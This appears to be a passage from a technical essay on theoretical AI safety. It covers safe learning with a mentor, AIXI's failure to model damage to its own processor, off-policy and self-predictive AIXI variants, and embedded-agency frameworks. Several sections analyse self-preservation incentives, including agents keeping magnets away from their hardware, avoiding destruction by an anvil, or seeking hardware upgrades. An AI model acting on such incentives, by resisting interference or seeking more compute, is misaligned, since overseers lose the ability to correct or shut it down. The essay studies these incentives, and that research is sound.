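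At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before every action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in that state, and if so, it delegates to the advisor. Suppose that one of two doors leads to a pit. The agent may want to go left, but one hypothesis places the pit behind the left door and implies that the advisor never goes there, so the agent delegates. When the advisor goes right, the agent rules out the hypothesis that the pit is behind the right door, so one delegation is enough to show which door is safe.

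Kosoy's rates depend on how far ahead the agent plans. With a discount of γ per step and α = 1 − γ, the average regret per step shrinks like α^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows like α^(−1/4). Leaving out constants, an agent that plans about 10,000 steps ahead has an average regret of 0.1 per step and delegates 10 times. At 100 million steps, the figures are 0.01 and 100. But the constants matter, because the regret bound grows slightly faster than the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so 100 hypotheses multiply it by more than 1,000. The theorem also requires finitely many states and actions, and the designers must tune the algorithm to a particular discount. AIXI, by contrast, considers infinitely many hypotheses and never returns to exactly the same history.

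### When the agent never sees the same situation twice

In the real world, an agent can't wait until it has seen the advisor act in every state. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that receives a new input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe, so the product of all payoffs is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step. The agent never observes these payoffs and learns only what the mentor would do.

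They first prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor goes to 0, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. To prove this, they divide the inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the agent can't use what it learns in one section to choose in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. With the risks used in the proof, each wrong action has on average only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent's chance of surviving all million steps is about 1 in 75,000.

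Plaut and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies that a learner could master if mistakes did no lasting harm. This excludes the patchwork of unrelated sections. The second assumption is local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as good as his own choice in a similar one:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

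Here μ is the payoff, π is the mentor's policy, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. Under these assumptions, the agent's additional risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor both go to 0 as the total number of steps grows. Plaut and colleagues left open whether such an agent could also earn a high reward in an environment with traps.

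Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) answer in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that it can, even with infinitely many states. Their agent starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and occasionally, at random, asks the mentor to check. The agent then looks for an earlier situation in which the mentor took the predicted action. If it finds one close enough to the present situation, it follows the prediction. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

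The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much harm each can do. Suppose a single number describes each situation and the agent runs for a million steps. If we ignore constants and logarithms, it asks about 32,000 random questions and makes about 32 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most about 0.001 to the risk, so the total additional risk is at most about 3 per cent. Plaut and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with such a guarantee against catastrophe earns nearly as much reward as the mentor would have earned by acting from the start.

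If n numbers describe each situation and there are T steps in total, the average regret and the share of steps with questions both shrink like T^(−1/(2n+2)). That expression falls to 1 per cent after 100 million steps for n = 1, 10^12 for n = 2 and 10^24 for n = 5. At one step per second, 10^12 steps take about 32,000 years. A camera image contains millions of numbers, so the theorem is useful only if a few features capture everything that matters for safety.

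The four approaches differ in what they assume and in what they count as success:

| Agent | Environments | Requirement on the mentor | Standard of comparison | Known rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | All computable ones | Policy in a countable class | Mentor, from the agent's current position | None |
| Pessimistic agent | A countable class that includes the true one | Policy in a countable class | Mentor, from the agent's current position | None for reward; a bound on the risk of each new event |
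| Kosoy's delegating agent | Finitely many, with finitely many states | Avoids traps and is sometimes optimal | Best policy, from the start | Average regret α^(1/4), delegations α^(−1/4) |
| Agent of Plaut and colleagues | Infinitely many states, with local generalisation | Fixed policy from a learnable class | Mentor, from the start | Average regret and share of questions T^(−1/(2n+2)) |

Local generalisation also depends on how we measure similarity. A robot one centimetre inside the edge of a cliff is physically close to a robot one centimetre beyond it, but an action that is safe for the first is useless to the second. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description of the situation would place the two far apart. The agent only needs a way to detect that a situation is unfamiliar, which is easier than producing the full description. But an agent that has never seen a cliff must still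 recognise the edge as unfamiliar before crossing it.

### What the agent inherits from its mentor

An agent that only matches its mentor makes fatal mistakes as often as the mentor does. If a mentor makes a fatal error once in 10,000 steps on average, he has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 steps, and an agent with no regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues think dangerous applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be best to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. Cohen and colleagues likewise want the mentor to be a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. They also suggest that the mentor could be an existing program known to be safe, which the agent could then learn to outperform.

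A lucky mentor can mislead the agent. If he steers a robot across a dangerous ledge 44 times and it survives, the robot becomes as confident as if it had crossed on its own. The theorem about unprecedented events no longer covers the crossing, because the mentor has set a precedent. But a human at a remote control has one advantage over the robot, which is that if the ledge collapses, he sees it happen and can steer the next robot away.

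A mentor also has to explore when he faces something outside his own experience. A surgeon can guide a robot through a familiar operation, but his first attempt at an operation that nobody has performed is an experiment. Deferring to him then lets someone with better judgement choose the experiment, but doesn't make it safe. One reader of Cohen's post doubted that exploration has to be so dangerous, since we know that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow and can do well without testing everything. Cohen answered that we are only fairly sure the laws won't change, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty force us to either give up some knowledge or risk destroying ourselves.

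It is still unclear how much ability the agent gives up. For general computable environments, Cohen and colleagues knew of no guarantee stronger than matching a mentor, except asymptotic optimality, which leads to the agent's destruction or incapacitation. Mentee and the pessimistic agent may do better than their mentors, but there is no theorem on how much better. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm never uses its rewards and learns only what the mentor would do, so it cannot find out that something else would work better. Kosoy's agent can approach the best policy even with a mediocre advisor, but only in a small, finite world.

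A careful mentor also never shows the agent the results of dangerous actions. He can show it hundreds of safe ways to lift an anvil, and it will learn to predict the result of each. But he never drops the anvil on the processor, so it learns nothing from him about what would happen if he did.

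## Teaching the agent that its hardware can be damaged

Engineers can supply some of the evidence that a careful mentor never shows the agent. Before letting the agent near an anvil, they can interfere with its processor in small, reversible ways, such as by holding a magnet against a circuit, and let the agent watch what its body does. If the wrong arm moves whenever the magnet is in place, the agent has reason to think that physical events can change its movements. It might then infer that crushing the processor would change them permanently.

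Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, treats such interference as action corruption, where the executed action differs from the one the agent chose. In an example he takes from the researcher Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up after a nuclear accident, and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its circuits, making it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

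### Why ordinary AIXI misses the lesson

AIXI's definition determines what it does after any history that its own choices could have produced. If a magnet changed one of its actions, the resulting history may not be one of these, so the definition needs an extension. The most natural extension accepts the history as it stands, updates the weights and picks the best action from there. AIXI is then like someone who takes over a video game from a clumsy friend and learns nothing about the rules from the friend's mistakes.

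This follows from how AIXI updates its beliefs. Each environment program takes the actions as input and predicts only the percepts, so no program gains weight by explaining why an action occurred.

Suppose AIXI controls a robot with a left button that gives a reward of 0.8 and a right button that gives none. A magnet on the robot's processor swaps the two actions. The robot's camera shows whether the magnet is there and which button the robot presses. AIXI gives a weight of 0.9 to the hypothesis that the magnet is harmless and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it swaps the actions. When engineers first attach the magnet, AIXI chooses left, because it expects a reward of 0.72 from left and 0.08 from right. The magnet swaps the action, so the robot presses the right button and receives no reward.

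The history now contains the action "right", an image of the right button and a reward of 0. The first hypothesis predicts this. The second loses all its weight, because it predicts that the magnet would turn "right" into a press of the left button and a reward of 0.8. The engineers' demonstration has convinced AIXI that the magnet is harmless. AIXI chooses left again at the next step and again receives no reward.

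The outcome depends on which action the history records. The AIXI specialist who discussed a fault after step 718 assumed that AIXI remembers the action it chose, so it can notice when its movements don't match its choices. But interference inside the processor may change the action before the machine records it, so that the record matches the movement. Hutter and Wyeth disagreed about the anvil for some time before they realised they were using different definitions of what AIXI does after such a history.

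### An agent that replays its choices

Wyeth and Hutter devised a version of AIXI that ignores the recorded actions. We can call it off-policy AIXI, because it deals with histories that its own policy would not have produced. Wyeth later named it "hardened AIXI", after the hardening of electronics against radiation. At every step it does the following:

1. It computes the action that AIXI would choose at the very beginning, a\*₁.
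2. It adds the first percept it actually received and computes what AIXI would choose next, a\*₂.
3. It continues in this way, with its own recomputed choices and the real percepts, until it reaches the present step, and outputs the choice for that step.

The agent must break ties between equally good actions by a fixed rule, because otherwise a replay could give a different answer from the original calculation. At step t, the replay makes an approximation of AIXI take about t times as long to converge, but the problem remains in the same computability class.

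Off-policy AIXI draws the opposite conclusion from the engineers' demonstration. Its replay shows that it chose left, while the camera shows the right button being pressed. The hypothesis that the magnet is harmless can't explain this, so it loses all its weight. At the next step the agent chooses right, the magnet changes this to left, and the robot earns 0.8.

| Step | Ordinary AIXI chooses | Robot presses | Reward | Off-policy AIXI chooses | Robot presses | Reward |
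|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the magnet | left | left | 0.8 | left | left | 0.8 |
| First step with the magnet | left | right | 0 | left | right | 0 |
| Second step with the magnet | left | right | 0 | right | left | 0.8 |

A stronger magnet might make the robot press either button at random. The robot's choice then has no effect on which button it presses, so its average reward falls to 0.4. Off-policy AIXI can learn this too, which gives it a reason to keep such magnets away from its processor.

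### What the theorem proves

Wyeth's theorem makes the comparison exact. Let μ be the environment without any interference, and let f be the corruption. When the agent chooses a, f gives the probability that the robot executes a′ instead, and this probability may depend on earlier percepts and executed actions. There are two ways to describe the same disturbance. We can treat f as part of the agent, so that a corrupted agent f∘π acts in the ordinary environment μ. Or we can treat it as part of the environment, so that an undamaged agent π acts in a changed environment μ_f:

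μ_f(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ over all a′₁…a′ₜ of μ(e₁…eₜ | a′₁…a′ₜ) · Π over i of f(a′ᵢ | aᵢ, earlier a′ and e)

The theorem is that, for every sequence of percepts e₁…eₜ, corrupted off-policy AIXI in μ receives that sequence with the same probability as uncorrupted AIXI in μ_f. The expected rewards are therefore also the same:

V(f∘π_off in μ) = V(π_AIXI in μ_f).

In the example, μ_f is a world where a magnet swaps the buttons' wiring. AIXI in that world would earn 0.8, then 0, then 0.8, the same rewards that off-policy AIXI earns with a magnet on its processor.

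The proof uses the fact that the agent's choices depend only on the percepts, so for each sequence of percepts the replay yields a single sequence of choices a\*. The joint probability of the percepts and some executed actions a′ is the probability μ assigns to the percepts given a′, multiplied by the probability that f turns a\* into a′. Summing over all a′ gives the definition of μ_f.

A corollary assumes that the percepts show which action the robot executed, as if AIXI could see itself in a mirror. Each sequence of percepts then fits only one sequence of executed actions, so the sum has only one term.

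The result is useful only if f and μ are computable. AIXI's mixture then contains μ_f, so AIXI can learn to predict μ_f, and therefore off-policy AIXI can too.

However, the theorem only guarantees that the off-policy version performs as well as AIXI would in μ_f. If AIXI would stop exploring too early there, or take a fatal risk, the off-policy version would too. A similar equation holds for any deterministic policy that replays its choices, even one that always drops the anvil.

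### From the magnet to the anvil

The claim that off-policy AIXI would avoid the anvil therefore needs a further argument, which is informal. The engineers let the agent collect data about the outside world, so that it learns what falling objects do to machines. They also tamper with its processor. The effects of this tampering follow the laws of physics that the agent is learning anyway, so a program that applies those laws to the processor needs few additional bits. This program predicts that an anvil would permanently disrupt the agent's actions, and probably that its reward would fall to 0 and stay there.

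Suppose that each kind of interference needs a separate 20-bit rule, while a program that applies its existing physics to the processor needs 100 extra bits, however many kinds there are. After three kinds of tampering, the list of separate rules takes 60 bits and has far more weight than the physical program. After six, the list takes 120 bits, and the physical program has about a million times as much weight. The list has no rule for anvils, so the engineers need to tamper with the processor in enough different ways for the physical program to outweigh it. Repeating the same test with the same magnet does not lengthen the list.

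The argument rests on four assumptions:

- The engineers have tampered with the hardware in enough different ways, without destroying it, before the agent gets powerful tools.
- The agent's percepts show what its body did.
- The machine already runs a very good approximation of AIXI, so that its replay is correct.
- The agent expects less reward after the destruction of its processor than it earns now.

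The last assumption is weaker than the one in Bensinger's dispute with Xia. The agent only has to expect that it will lose control and get less reward as a result, not that its percepts will end. If an operator gives the robot a reward of 0.8 per step whether or not it works, losing control doesn't reduce its reward, and the agent may drop the anvil for a small expected gain.

The first assumption is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the agent has recovered from every disturbance in its record once the engineers removed the cause. A rule that all interference is temporary fits this record as well as the laws of physics do. To choose between them, the agent needs evidence of permanent damage, which it can get only from other machines. The engineers could show it a crushed computer that stays broken after they lift the anvil off. The agent can then apply the same physics to its own processor,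 whose circuits it already knows affect its movements.

The tampering could also lead off-policy AIXI to conclude, as Christiano feared, that its choices never have any effect. Wyeth answers that a simulation of the processor can't predict AIXI's choices with certainty, whereas the replay gives them exactly. If the simulation assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right action at each step, 100 undisturbed steps reduce its weight by a factor of about 38,000 relative to a program that reads the choices. When a magnet is in place, the movements can be predicted from the physics of the circuit but no longer from the choices. The agent should therefore come to believe that its choices matter except when something interferes with the hardware.

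### Memory, upgrades and limited computation

Action corruption is only one of the ways a processor can fail. Bensinger objected that even an AIXI with accurate models of its hardware would always predict that its future actions result from updating on its present memories. Off-policy AIXI can learn that its body may not carry out its choices, but it still treats its stored percepts as accurate. If radiation changes those percepts, the replay produces choices that the agent never made. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because f changes only actions, not the record of percepts.

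Upgrades pose a different problem. A real machine would run an approximation of AIXI, and a faster processor would give a better one. After an upgrade, the agent might learn from the replay that some of its earlier actions were mistakes. It could class those as corrupted actions and conclude that more computing power reduces corruption, which would lead it to seek upgrades. Wyeth has not been able to prove this, because the approximation may not improve steadily as it gets more computing time. The effects of gaining computing power are also harder to predict than the effects of losing it. An agent can often predict what a weaker version of itself would do, but if it could work out everything a much more capable version would do, it wouldn't need the upgrade.

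The theory of AIXI also barely covers agents that must limit their computation. Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, described a game in which an agent can take one prize from a box or crack the box open and take ten. Cracking the box requires a long calculation, which heats up the agent's hardware, and a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if it detects the heat. Soares argued that AIXI could not foresee that its calculation would destroy the prizes. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations would learn their effects as it learns any other regularity. He considers the problem harder if the heat makes the hardware take unintended decisions. But he no longer thinks the theory of AIXI can directly solve the problems of limited computation, since an agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad.

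MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* raises the more general concern that AIXI defines rational behaviour only for an agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about. A robot is smaller than its world, so its replay is only as good as its approximation, and errors in the approximation can look like damage or hide it.

Wyeth's agent also learns about its embodiment only from disturbances to its own performance. Seeing that computers exist may not be enough to make it consider that it runs on one, though Wyeth is not sure whether this is true or would matter in practice.

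### Agents that predict their own actions

Replaying is unnecessary if the agent's hypotheses must explain its actions, as they do in Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI. If the robot presses the left button without the magnet and the right button with it, the agent gives more weight to programs that connect the magnet to the change of button.

The drawback is that joint AIXI has a weaker guarantee of learning. The guarantee fails on some sequences of actions, where the probability that joint AIXI's beliefs assign to the whole series of percepts goes to 0. In AIXI's usual mixture, that probability stays above a fixed positive number. The sequences that cause this failure must be uncomputable, but the actions of an agent of AIXI's type are generally uncomputable too, so we can't rule the sequences out on that ground. Rescaling helps in deterministic environments, but hardware faults such as bits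 flipped by radiation are random. Wyeth and Hutter leave the random case open and think a positive result is unlikely.

Predicting past actions is also not enough. Like AIXI, Joint AIXI plans on the assumption that it will choose the best action at every later step, so it can't expect to act badly after an accident.

Self-AIXI drops the assumption. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define it with two separate mixtures, one over environments, ξ, and one over policies, ζ. The agent learns from its own record which policy it seems to follow, and then takes the action with the highest value if it continues to act as predicted:

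a = argmax over a of Q(h, a), with ξ as the environment and ζ as the future policy.

It therefore optimises only the present step and predicts the rest. Catt and colleagues prove that its value approaches AIXI's if its own policy is among those it considers and it is "sensible off-policy", which limits how wrong it can be about actions it doesn't take. They chose AIXI as the standard rather than asymptotic optimality partly because asymptotically optimal agents die, but an agent that comes to behave like AIXI will also come to make AIXI's mistakes.

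Wyeth objects that the second condition nearly assumes the conclusion. He gives the example of an agent on an island that could easily swim to a better one, but could also choose to sink once it is in the water. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving is worth 0.9 and drowning is worth 0. An agent that plans its later actions jumps in and swims. An agent that predicts them jumps only if it thinks it is more than 56 per cent likely to swim, and if it never jumps, it may never find out that it would have swum. An agent that distrusts its own future actions is more careful about accidents, but may also avoid a safe and rewarding action. Wyeth published a theorem that such an agent is nearly optimal if it starts with enough trust in itself, but later marked the proof as broken.

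The offer of a small payment for wearing the magnet separates the three designs. Suppose the robot can earn an additional 0.1 per step if it keeps the magnet on its processor:

- Ordinary AIXI expects 0.9 per step with the magnet. It accepts, receives 0.1 and doesn't learn from the loss.
- Off-policy AIXI has learned to reverse its choices, so it accepts and earns 0.9.
- An agent that correctly predicts its own executed actions expects to press the wrong button and earn 0.1. It refuses and keeps its 0.8.

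If somebody forces the magnet on the third agent, it still chooses left and gets nothing, because it selects the intended result without correcting for the swap. No agent can correct for an anvil, so the second and third designs could both have a reason to avoid it.

### Agents inside their environment

Self-AIXI's guarantee requires a set of policies that includes its own, and Catt and colleagues gave no example of such a set. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) constructs one with reflective oracles, which reflective AIXI also uses. As *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) explains, these oracles answer whether a randomized program's chance of producing a given output is above a given number. An algorithm can approximate at least one such oracle in the limit, so agents that use it are no harder to compute than AIXI.

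An oracle removes the objection that AIXI is too complex to appear in its own mixture, but this alone doesn't make the agent expect damage. Reflective AIXI can still plan as if it will always control its actions. Wyeth therefore combines the oracle with joint prediction and Self-AIXI's one-step planning. The resulting agent can learn how often its hardware fails if the environment, the agent and the corruption are all computable with the oracle. But there are many possible oracles, and no agreed way to choose among the agents they define.

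*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* likewise replaces environments with "universes" that describe the agent and its surroundings together, including how the agent learns. Its prior favours universes with similar agents, because one piece of code can describe several such agents. This bears on the dispute about twins, since an agent that sees an anvil crush a machine of its own type would have a reason to predict the same for itself. A universe where anvils crushed other machines of that type but not the agent would need a longer description.

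Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go further and let the environment compute the agent. The agent's program is a string of bits in the world, and the world determines what those bits become at the next step. If πₜ stands for the agent's bits at step t, u for the utility and ρ for the probabilities of the world, the value is

V(π before t) = Σ over πₜ of ρ(πₜ | π before t) · [γₜ · u(π up to t) + V(π up to t)].

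The agent no longer has a separate policy that could survive the anvil. In one of their examples, the world is a grid of cells that follow simple rules, and the agent is a pattern of cells with a "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Patterns moving in from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial program is the one that keeps it intact longest on average.

Such a program avoids destruction because its designers chose it using an estimate of the world's rules. Orseau and Ring note that only whatever sets the initial program makes a genuine choice. They also show that no agent does well in every environment if the environment can read its code, because some environment always gives that agent 0 and every other agent 1. Wyeth and Hutter think the framework captures all the problems of embeddedness but makes too few assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence.

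Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, describes the world from outside and lets the agent search for itself in it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she says that a universe runs a program if the universe would look different if the program's output were different. If an anvil crushes the only computer that runs the agent, nothing afterwards depends on what the agent would have chosen, so the agent can represent its own destruction.

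Kosoy illustrates this change with a towel over a camera. For an agent like AIXI, a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black is only slightly longer than ordinary physics, because "all pixels black" is a short description of a percept. Described from outside the agent, the same hypothesis needs a law of nature that refers to one particular camera, which makes it much less probable. Many of the hypotheses in which AIXI receives a reward after the anvil falls are of this kind.

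However, an agent of Kosoy's type need not avoid destruction. It has no concept of how many copies of it exist with the same experience, so it could lose nine of ten identical machines without counting that as a loss in itself. Its goal can also concern things it never observes, including what happens after it is destroyed, so it could let the anvil fall if it expected the world to meet that goal better without it.
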